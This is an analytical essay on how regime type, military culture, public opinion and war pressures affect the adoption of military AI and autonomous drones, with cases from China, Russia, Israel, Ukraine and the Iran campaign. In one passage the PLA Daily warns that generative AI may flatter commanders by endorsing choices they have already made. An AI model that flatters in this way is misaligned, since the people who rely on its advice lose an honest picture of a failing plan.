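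But democracies also have a stronger reason to automate, because voters dislike losing soldiers. Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict* describes three political scientists' argument that removing the pilot changes how leaders decide whether to strike. An elected leader who puts no pilot at risk may strike more readily. Jonathan Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* (2014) adds a financial motive. In an unequal democracy the typical voter pays a small share of the taxes, so an army that relies on expensive equipment instead of conscripts is a bargain for that voter. An autocrat worries less about voters but may want armed drones to use against his own population.

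### Who acquires armed drones

The best data on regimes and uncrewed weapons are on armed drones, nearly all of which are remotely operated. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat were more likely to seek them, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated models. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than mixed regimes, which combine elections with authoritarian practices.

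Full democracies did not lag behind mixed regimes, which have weaker checks, and this suggests that democratic checks were not a strong brake. The checks may still have slowed democracies, since casualty aversion pushes the other way and the data show only the net result.

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) follows the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Regime type made no significant difference through 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain armed drones, a change Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China's entry into the export market.

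*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them by 2019. The full article, reprinted in Majalla, adds that 11 of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies when they first did so. The United States exported armed drones only to France. From 2011 to 2019, a non-democracy's chance of obtaining armed drones was over eight times that of a democracy.

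Much of this gap came from the exporters' rules. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement of 1987, commits its members in most cases not to export systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. Its drafters had missiles in mind, but it also covered large drones. China is not a formal member and imposes fewer conditions on buyers. American rules of 2015 barred buyers from using the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people.

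The change after 2011 is therefore little evidence about brakes inside the buying countries. Many of these governments had probably wanted armed drones earlier but had no seller, which fits Horowitz's older theory that adoption depends on capacity. The lack of a regime effect before 2011 is also weak evidence, because only three countries had acquired them by then and all three were democracies.

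American limits on drone exports mostly held back other democracies, while autocracies bought from China. In July 2020 the Trump administration loosened those limits by reclassifying drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour. Iran and Turkey have since become exporters too (Foreign Affairs, 2022), so a refusal by any one seller now matters less.

No comparable dataset appears to exist for autonomous weapons. Analysts can count drones on a runway from satellite pictures, but they cannot see whether the software is allowed to choose a target. The evidence on machine decisions comes from individual countries.

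### China's party army

China is the most important case because it has a large technology industry and a ruling party that distrusts independent officers. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), serve the Communist Party rather than the state. The PLA aims for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI processes battlefield data and helps commanders decide quickly, according to FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025). NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command and control as the next step, though a distant one. The PLA is also developing drone swarms that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate an attack.

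PLA units have two leaders, a commander who runs operations and a political commissar who is responsible for ideology and loyalty. The two have equal authority and must agree on major decisions, according to T2COM (2025), the US Army's training command. Party committees inside units also limit how much junior leaders decide for themselves, and promotions reward discipline and reliability, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

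PLA doctrine nevertheless calls for mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and lets subordinates choose the means. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a paper from the German research institute SWP, argues that President Xi Jinping's concentration of power in his own hands and his insistence on party discipline conflict with this model.

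### Does party control slow delegation or speed it up?

Party control could slow delegation to machines, because an army that hesitates to let its captains make decisions is unlikely to trust their machines with them. Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army officer who studies the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that dual command "may hinder rapid AI decision making". Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, also thinks centralised decision-making may prevent the PLA from making full use of AI advice. He lists other obstacles, including dependence on foreign chips and a possible shortage of skilled staff, so a slow rollout in China would not prove that party control caused it.

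Suppose analysts need an hour to find a target, and the commander and commissar then need 20 minutes to agree on attacking it. Software that does the analysis in one minute cuts the total from 80 minutes to 21, but raises the share of time spent reaching agreement from 25 percent to 95 percent. The party can accept that delay, or it can have the commander and commissar approve rules in advance for the software to apply.

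The opposite view is that the party will come to trust machines more than officers. War on the Rocks traces both the recent purges of generals and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI to Xi's problem of controlling an army whose competence he doubts. An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force similarly argues that China is relying on AI to compensate for weakened command structures. It adds that political pressure distorts the data these systems use.

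Xi's purges of China's military have been severe. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) identified 101 senior officers who had been purged or possibly purged since 2022. The authorities had confirmed only 36 of these cases, and the other 65 officers are counted mainly because they missed meetings they should have attended. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or were promoted to that rank later, 41 were on the list.

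On 21 September 2026 the Chinese Communist Party expelled Zhang Youxia, formerly the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the former chief of its joint staff, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The leadership accused them of disloyalty as well as corruption, The Straits Times reported in *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

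That left the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, with two members, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. In October the party also gave Zhang a seat on the Politburo, its top governing body (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026). Zhang has led the purges, according to Wright's *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (2026). Fravel's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* points out that Zhang is a commissar who has spent his career on discipline and personnel rather than operations. Xi has started to fill vacancies at lower levels, and by early November observers had identified new regional commanders from their insignia and seats at a party meeting, according to The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

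It is less certain that the purges push China towards military automation. Operational commanders made up 61 percent of the serving officers on the list, which fits the idea that Xi distrusts the people who make battlefield decisions. But he has also removed many commissars, including the head of the department for political work. Chinese strategists were writing about intelligentized warfare by 2020, about three years before this round of purges began, so the purges may have strengthened China's interest in AI but did not create it.

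The PLA purges may make AI harder to use. Lin and colleagues found that daily operations continued much as before, but large exercises suffered. In 2024 the PLA launched major drills around Taiwan within three or four days of events that angered Beijing, whereas in 2025 it took 19 days in April and 12 in December. Commanders learn through these exercises what an AI system can do, and the purges hit the departments that plan them especially hard.

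### Chinese doubts about military AI

Chinese defence experts have many of the same worries as American ones. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET review of more than 50 Chinese articles, found that many writers feared untrustworthy systems would kill civilians, hit friendly troops or fail in battle. They also criticised the PLA's data, sensors and testing standards. Some Chinese experts feared rapid escalation, possibly to nuclear war, according to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*.

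Many of these writers want the PLA to develop and use AI systems it can trust, so their objections are more likely to delay particular systems than to prevent automation. Outsiders cannot tell how much the articles influence the officials who buy weapons.

China's military newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has warned that generative AI may flatter its users by endorsing choices they have already made and ignoring alternatives. The *South China Morning Post*, which reported the warning, notes that Beijing has repeatedly said AI should not replace human decisions on the battlefield. Such flattery would be especially dangerous in an army whose officers are afraid to contradict their superiors, because commanders would not learn from either their staff or the software that a plan was failing.

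Party control probably has opposite effects on automation and delegation. It discourages the PLA from giving junior officers, or machines under their command, the authority to decide. It does much less to discourage software that informs and monitors from above, and may well encourage it. Good evidence shows that the party centralises decisions, but the claim that this speeds up automation is mostly inferred from the timing of the purges. A useful test will be whether a local commander may switch on the PLA's drone swarms without the commissar's agreement. If so, the party has loosened its control for the sake of speed.

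### Russia after the Wagner mutiny

Russia's rulers control the military mainly through the security services and rival armed forces. Officers of the FSB, the domestic security service, work inside military units and watch for disloyalty. The National Guard, which President Putin created in 2016, answers directly to him. Regular officers have seldom tried to take power. Brian Taylor's *Politics and the Russian Army* (2003) attributes this largely to their belief that soldiers should stay out of politics.

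The most serious recent threat came in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his private army, the Wagner mercenaries, towards Moscow and then turned them back. That summer a new law allowed the National Guard to have heavy weapons, a standard coup-proofing measure. In May 2024 Putin appointed Andrei Belousov, a civilian economist, as defence minister, and investigators arrested several senior defence officials for corruption around the same time.

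Russia expanded its drone forces after the Wagner mutiny of June 2023 and gave them their own branch, which suggests that fear of mutiny is not a strong brake on automation. This is only weak evidence about autocracies in general, because the war in Ukraine made drones too useful to withhold. Most of these drones also need a pilot, and scattered crews near the front are poorly placed to seize the capital, so Putin could expand the drone force without much risk to himself.

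Russia's choices also affect China. The PLA studies what Russian units improvise in combat and refines it in controlled trials, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Authoritarian Learning*. An autocracy at peace can thus learn from another's war, although borrowed tactics do not give its officers practice.

### Israel's early start

Israel shows that a democracy can be early to automate part of its targeting. Its military called the May 2021 fighting in Gaza the first AI war. Aviv Kochavi, who led the armed forces at the time, later said that one system had produced 100 new targets a day, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

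Israel's democratic institutions exposed and regulated the use of force more than they prevented it. In 2006 its Supreme Court declined to ban targeted killings but set conditions for them, including an investigation afterwards. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Lavender program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The military replied that analysts had to check targets independently. The report drew worldwide attention, but Israel did not renounce such software.

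Microsoft, a foreign supplier, imposed a narrower limit in September 2025, when it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. As in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the customer could turn to other suppliers, and the unit reportedly planned to move the data to another company's cloud.

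Israel has a small population, frequent wars and a strong software industry, all of which favour automation. Democracies that face less danger may give their courts and legislatures more weight.

### What the public will accept

People in different countries have fairly similar views on military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

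The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support. Respondents everywhere preferred non-lethal uses, but this preference was weaker in China and Taiwan than in Europe. Since China is an autocracy and Taiwan is a democracy, regime type is unlikely to explain the difference.

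Earlier polls found more hostility. In December 2020 Ipsos polled people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. About 62 percent overall opposed them, compared with 58 percent in Russia, 55 percent in the United States and 53 percent in both China and Israel. Wording probably explains part of the difference, because Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system.

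Experiments suggest that public opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when people see a military need for them. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz varied the circumstances he described to Americans. Support for developing the weapons rose in scenarios where other countries or armed groups were developing them, and support for using them rose where they would protect American troops. Competition and casualty aversion can therefore weaken this brake when governments most want the weapons. Jungherr and colleagues found a similar pattern, though only a correlation, in which people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, possibly because they expected rivals to use it.

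None of these surveys measured whether opinion changes policy. Germany may be the closest example. Its defence ministers argued for armed drones from about 2013, but in December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the government, still withheld their agreement and called for more public debate. Parliamentary committees approved weapons for Germany's Heron drones only in April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Coalition politics and party leaders' convictions also contributed to the delay, so it is hard to say how much of it public opinion caused.

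The German case also concerned remotely operated aircraft. No government is publicly known to have given up an autonomous weapon because its voters objected. In a democracy, such objections are more likely to affect how a government describes a weapon and what supervision it promises. Chinese citizens who dislike autonomous weapons cannot express that view in an election or safely organise a campaign against them.

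### Brakes by type of government

In the table, "evidence" means that studies or documented cases, even if few, directly concern the brake. "Inference" means that the entry follows from theory or from research on armies without such machines.

| Brake | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Service culture | Evidence: American pilots steered drones into supporting roles | Inference: officers there also have careers and favourite weapons to protect |
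| Officers' fear of blame | Inference: officers distrust machines in surveys, but nobody has isolated blame as the cause | Inference: officers may wait for orders, or follow the software if superiors endorse it |
| Rulers' distrust of officers | Inference: weak where coups are rare | Inference: slows delegation to junior levels, may speed automation at the centre |
| Experts' doubts about reliability | Evidence: American testers and reviewers can delay weapons | Evidence: Chinese experts publish similar doubts, with unknown effect |
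| Legislatures and courts | Evidence: Germany's parliament delayed armed drones, while Israel's courts regulated strikes | Inference: little independent power to refuse |
| Suppliers | Evidence: Anthropic and Microsoft refused some uses, but customers had alternatives | Inference: firms can seldom refuse the state |
| Public opinion | Evidence: voters dislike fully autonomous weapons most, with little known effect on policy | Inference: Chinese respondents have similar views but few ways to act on them |

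## Do the brakes hold in war?

German politicians argued for about nine years over whether to arm drones, then agreed six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If danger can end resistance that fast, brakes that work in peacetime may fail in war, when the pressure to automate is greatest. In his study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, the former Army aviator Steckler tried to predict which brakes would fail. The wars in Ukraine, Iran and Gaza partly test his forecast.

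### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler used autonomous drones as his case study because they are among the hardest forms of military AI to adopt. He identified eight barriers to adoption, drawing on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence firms and universities.

| Barrier | Example | Steckler's forecast for a total war with a peer |
|---|---|---|
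| Technical problems | Recognition software does about 30 percent worse on a drone's small computer than in the laboratory | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Slows the early stages, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Contracting rules held up Replicator | Speed up sharply |
| Political obstacles | Members of Congress protect weapons that bring jobs | Among the first to fall |
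| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but missing parts and high wages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | A missile-defence system ordered in 1992 reached troops in 2008 | Speeds up, but some minimum standard survives |
| Integration | Units need training, doctrine, spare parts and radio frequencies | Remains difficult, however urgent the need |
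| Oversight | A commander has to approve an attack | Remains, unless the war is far larger and faster than any so far |

Steckler considers these barriers significant in peacetime and even in a limited war. The political barrier is lower than usual now, since both parties want the Pentagon to buy weapons faster. In a total war with a country such as China, he expects Congress to stop quarrelling over individual budget lines and officials to drop slow procedures, much as the US government set up the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Officers would cling to familiar weapons at first but change their minds once they saw the consequences.

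The barriers Steckler expects to give way first depend mostly on what people are willing to do, while those he expects to last depend mostly on what a country is able to do. This is close to Horowitz's theory that capacity sets the pace of adoption. Oversight is an exception because it is a matter of choice, yet Steckler finds it hard to imagine commanders losing their authority over the use of force in the near future.

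His forecast is an informed judgement. He does not estimate how many months of delay each barrier causes, and great powers have not fought a total war since 1945. In smaller wars, urgent need has not guaranteed a quick response. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan made urgent requests for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and hundreds of people died because of delays of several years.

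Steckler argues that even if all resistance to automation collapsed on the first day of a war, factories, training and doctrine would need months or years to catch up. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine should get F-16 fighters, a proven aircraft. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. Resistance that ends when war begins can therefore still affect how a country fights, because the country has already lost years in which it could have prepared.

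### How quickly Ukraine's commanders changed their minds

Ukraine's experience fits the forecast about culture. The senior leaders who thought first-person-view drones, and later fibre-optic ones, were too low-tech did not resist them for long. Ukrainian volunteers were flying armed first-person-view drones in 2022, and in December 2023 President Zelensky promised a million of them for the following year. Russian fibre-optic drones appeared in the spring of 2024, and Ukrainian units had their own in large numbers during 2025. Nobody recorded when the doubters gave in, so these dates can only roughly suggest the delays, which were perhaps a year or a year and a half, compared with about 25 years for the British army over the machine gun.

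Besides the danger, low prices and faster approval helped Ukraine adopt drones quickly. Most of these drones cost less than $1,000, so a brigade could get them from donors without waiting for headquarters, whereas no American squadron could have bought itself a UCLASS. Ukraine also cut testing and approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that failures at the front did not worry him because "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

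The commanders had resisted remotely operated aircraft, though, rather than machine decisions. Fibre-optic cable even lets armies avoid delegating to software. The war ended a prejudice against cheap drones and gave both armies a reason to spend heavily on keeping a person at the controls.

### How much the drones decide in late 2026

Most AI in Ukrainian and Russian drones works in the last stage of an attack, after a pilot has picked the target. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remain imprecise. If a drone costs $500 and 15 percent get through, each arrival costs about $3,300. Adding a $300 guidance module raises the price to $800, but if 75 percent then get through, the cost per arrival falls to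 about $1,070. An army short of drones and pilots would have a strong reason to add the module.

Letting the drone choose its target is a further step. In 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to engage. That still seems broadly true. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and kept recruiting, which it would be unlikely to do if software could replace them. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Zelensky has warned that AI might start to lead battlefield decisions in 2027, which implies that he does not think it leads them now.

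Steckler went further in August 2026 and wrote that every uncrewed system still needed at least one human pilot. Within weeks, Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported a strike that contradicted this. On 6 July, a small Russian drone with no pilot guiding it had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its own target there, most likely propane tanks, but it hit a wall instead.

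The evidence for this is fairly good. Investigators found drones without antennas and recovered a small Nvidia computer whose unencrypted code showed what kinds of object the drone would attack. Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising such a weapon, but they showed reporters similar wreckage, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. The drone worked much like the hypothetical launcher-hunting weapon that would need senior review in the United States, except that its search area was a petrol station rather than a 20-kilometre square.

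Ukraine has experimented too. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that in a single test about two years earlier, ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut, set to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with self-guiding drones on 2 December 2026. Some Russian designs can also select targets, but it is unclear whether the drones over Kyiv did. Both sides now have weapons that can choose what to attack, but neither appears to rely on them.

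### Parts, data and reliability

A president's order cannot supply parts that the country does not make. Ukraine has tried for years to stop using Chinese drone components but still uses them. Americans would struggle more, according to a manufacturer quoted by Steckler, because the United States restricts Chinese parts in weapons, which makes building a drone there "literally 100 times more expensive". Congress could lift the restriction in an emergency, but that would help little if the enemy were China. The computers that make a drone autonomous are much easier to get. Nvidia does not sell its module in Russia, yet resellers there offer it widely for a few hundred dollars, and Kryzhanivska describes Russian systems that run on hobbyists' computers costing about $100.

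Data limits automation differently, because war both increases the need for it and supplies it. The driverless-car company Waymo has recorded more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate. No similar record exists for battlefields, where the enemy also builds decoys to mislead the software. Armies at war can collect their own data. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, believes Russia recently sent 60 to 65 jet drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their guidance. An army at peace cannot gather data this way, which makes Steckler's warning about starting late more serious.

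Unreliable software restrains an army only as far as the army cares about mistakes. A drone that confuses one vehicle with another is dangerous to use near friendly infantry. The same error matters far less to a government firing into an enemy city with little concern for civilians, since almost anything the drone hits there belongs to the other side. This may help explain why Russia has been testing self-targeting drones over Zaporizhzhia. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, but a government can ignore the law in a way it cannot ignore a physical limit such as a shortage of batteries.

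### Faster targeting in Iran

Software that recommends targets needs no motors or batteries, so it can spread faster than drones. Image recognition raised Maven's daily capacity from under 100 targets to 1,000, and Anthropic's Claude then raised it to 5,000. In 2026 American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, according to Just Security, and struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The Pentagon's AI chief told a House subcommittee that synchronising targeting now took hours instead of weeks (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

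Officials insisted that people still made the decisions. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Hegseth told senators, as quoted in NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. No public evidence contradicts them, but it is much harder to establish how carefully anyone examined each target.

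Commanders can use the time that software saves either to check targets better or to strike more of them. Suppose 50 people each spend 12 hours a day checking targets, or 600 hours in total. They would have six hours per target for 100 targets, 36 minutes for 1,000, and about seven minutes for 5,000. American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over those 38 days, far fewer than Maven could process. If the hypothetical 50 people had spent all their time on those 340, they would have had about an hour and three-quarters for each.

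The opening day, 28 February, left the least time. Two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab that day, killing an estimated 150 to 175 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, so the headline overstates AI's role. Just Security adds that commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. If that is right, a check worked but commanders overrode it.

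More time per target might not have saved the school. Planners usually prepare the first day's targets before a war begins, and they needed a recent picture and someone whose job was to ask for one. The Pentagon had already cut its civilian-protection staff, so this brake was weak before the war started.

The Pentagon still does not appear to have released the full findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, senior officials planned to withhold the review until after the November elections, according to DeCamp (2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

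On 16 September witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. The commission cannot send bills to the House. The witnesses' worry is still reasonable. Nobody can say with confidence how many errors a person catches with seven minutes for each target, and according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), current tests reveal little about how AI systems behave under military time pressure or how far tired operators come to depend on them.

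### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried approval is +972's reporting on Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas attack of October 2023. According to +972, the military adopted Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding about 90 percent of the names correct. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. On those figures, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and roughly 3,700 of them would be mistakes.

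The military disputes this account. Kahn and colleagues doubt it too, and think senior commanders set the standard of certainty. +972 also reported that commanders accepted more civilian deaths for each militant than in earlier wars. Fear and anger after the attack may explain why commanders lowered their standards, but even if the decision was theirs, the software let them apply the lower standards to thousands of people instead of dozens.

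Retired general David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike from AI that controls it, Task & Purpose reports. By that test, neither Israel nor the United States has handed over control. The distinction is clear in a formal chain of command, but it means much less when an officer has 20 seconds to decide and no independent information. In both wars, governments kept human approval, but in Gaza at least it seems to have become a weaker check.

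### Do loosened rules come back?

Submarine warfare is a discouraging precedent. In 1930 the United States accepted a treaty rule that a submarine must generally get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal still treated the rule as law and found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken it. But it did not base his sentence on this, partly because Admiral Nimitz had testified that American submarines fought the same way. No navy has fought a comparable campaign against merchant shipping since, so nobody knows whether the rule would last longer next time.

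Congress has responded to the Iran campaign by proposing new rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes an attempt to govern decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 appears not to cover. In July three House members from both parties introduced a bill to require meaningful human oversight, or a human decision-maker, for any intentionally lethal strike by an AI-enabled weapon (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law, and both would add limits rather than restore ones the war had removed.

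Accidents may do more than peace to restore controls. The Defense Science Board did not recommend giving Patriot crews more control until their batteries had shot down friendly aircraft. Minab could have a similar effect, but withholding the review makes that less likely, because legislators cannot easily fix a failure they are not allowed to read about.

Staff are also harder to restore than rules. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office to cut its workforce by nearly 74 percent. A later defense secretary could reverse that order in a day but would need years to replace the experienced people who left.

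### When a check helps an army fight

Some checks are worth the time they take. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and Steckler notes that engine problems destroyed more of the aircraft than the enemy did. In Vietnam, marines had to fight with the M-16, a hastily fielded rifle that often failed.

Whether a test is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and how long the war lasts. Suppose a unit flies 100 drones a week for ten weeks and 30 percent of them hit, for a total of 300 hits. If a two-week test reveals a fault, and fixing it raises the hit rate to 40 percent, the unit flies for only eight weeks but gets 320 hits. An eight-week test would leave only two weeks of flying and 80 hits. Ukraine's two-week approvals therefore make sense for cheap drones. A longer test is easier to justify for a weapon that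 could hit friendly troops, because its failures can do more harm than a miss.

Checks also affect whether anyone uses a weapon after it is delivered. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, one warship's captain put off installing an AI software update. A defence official told Steckler that the captain was unsure about using the system in combat. Realistic tests and some training with the software might have changed the captain's mind, but faster approval in Washington would not have.
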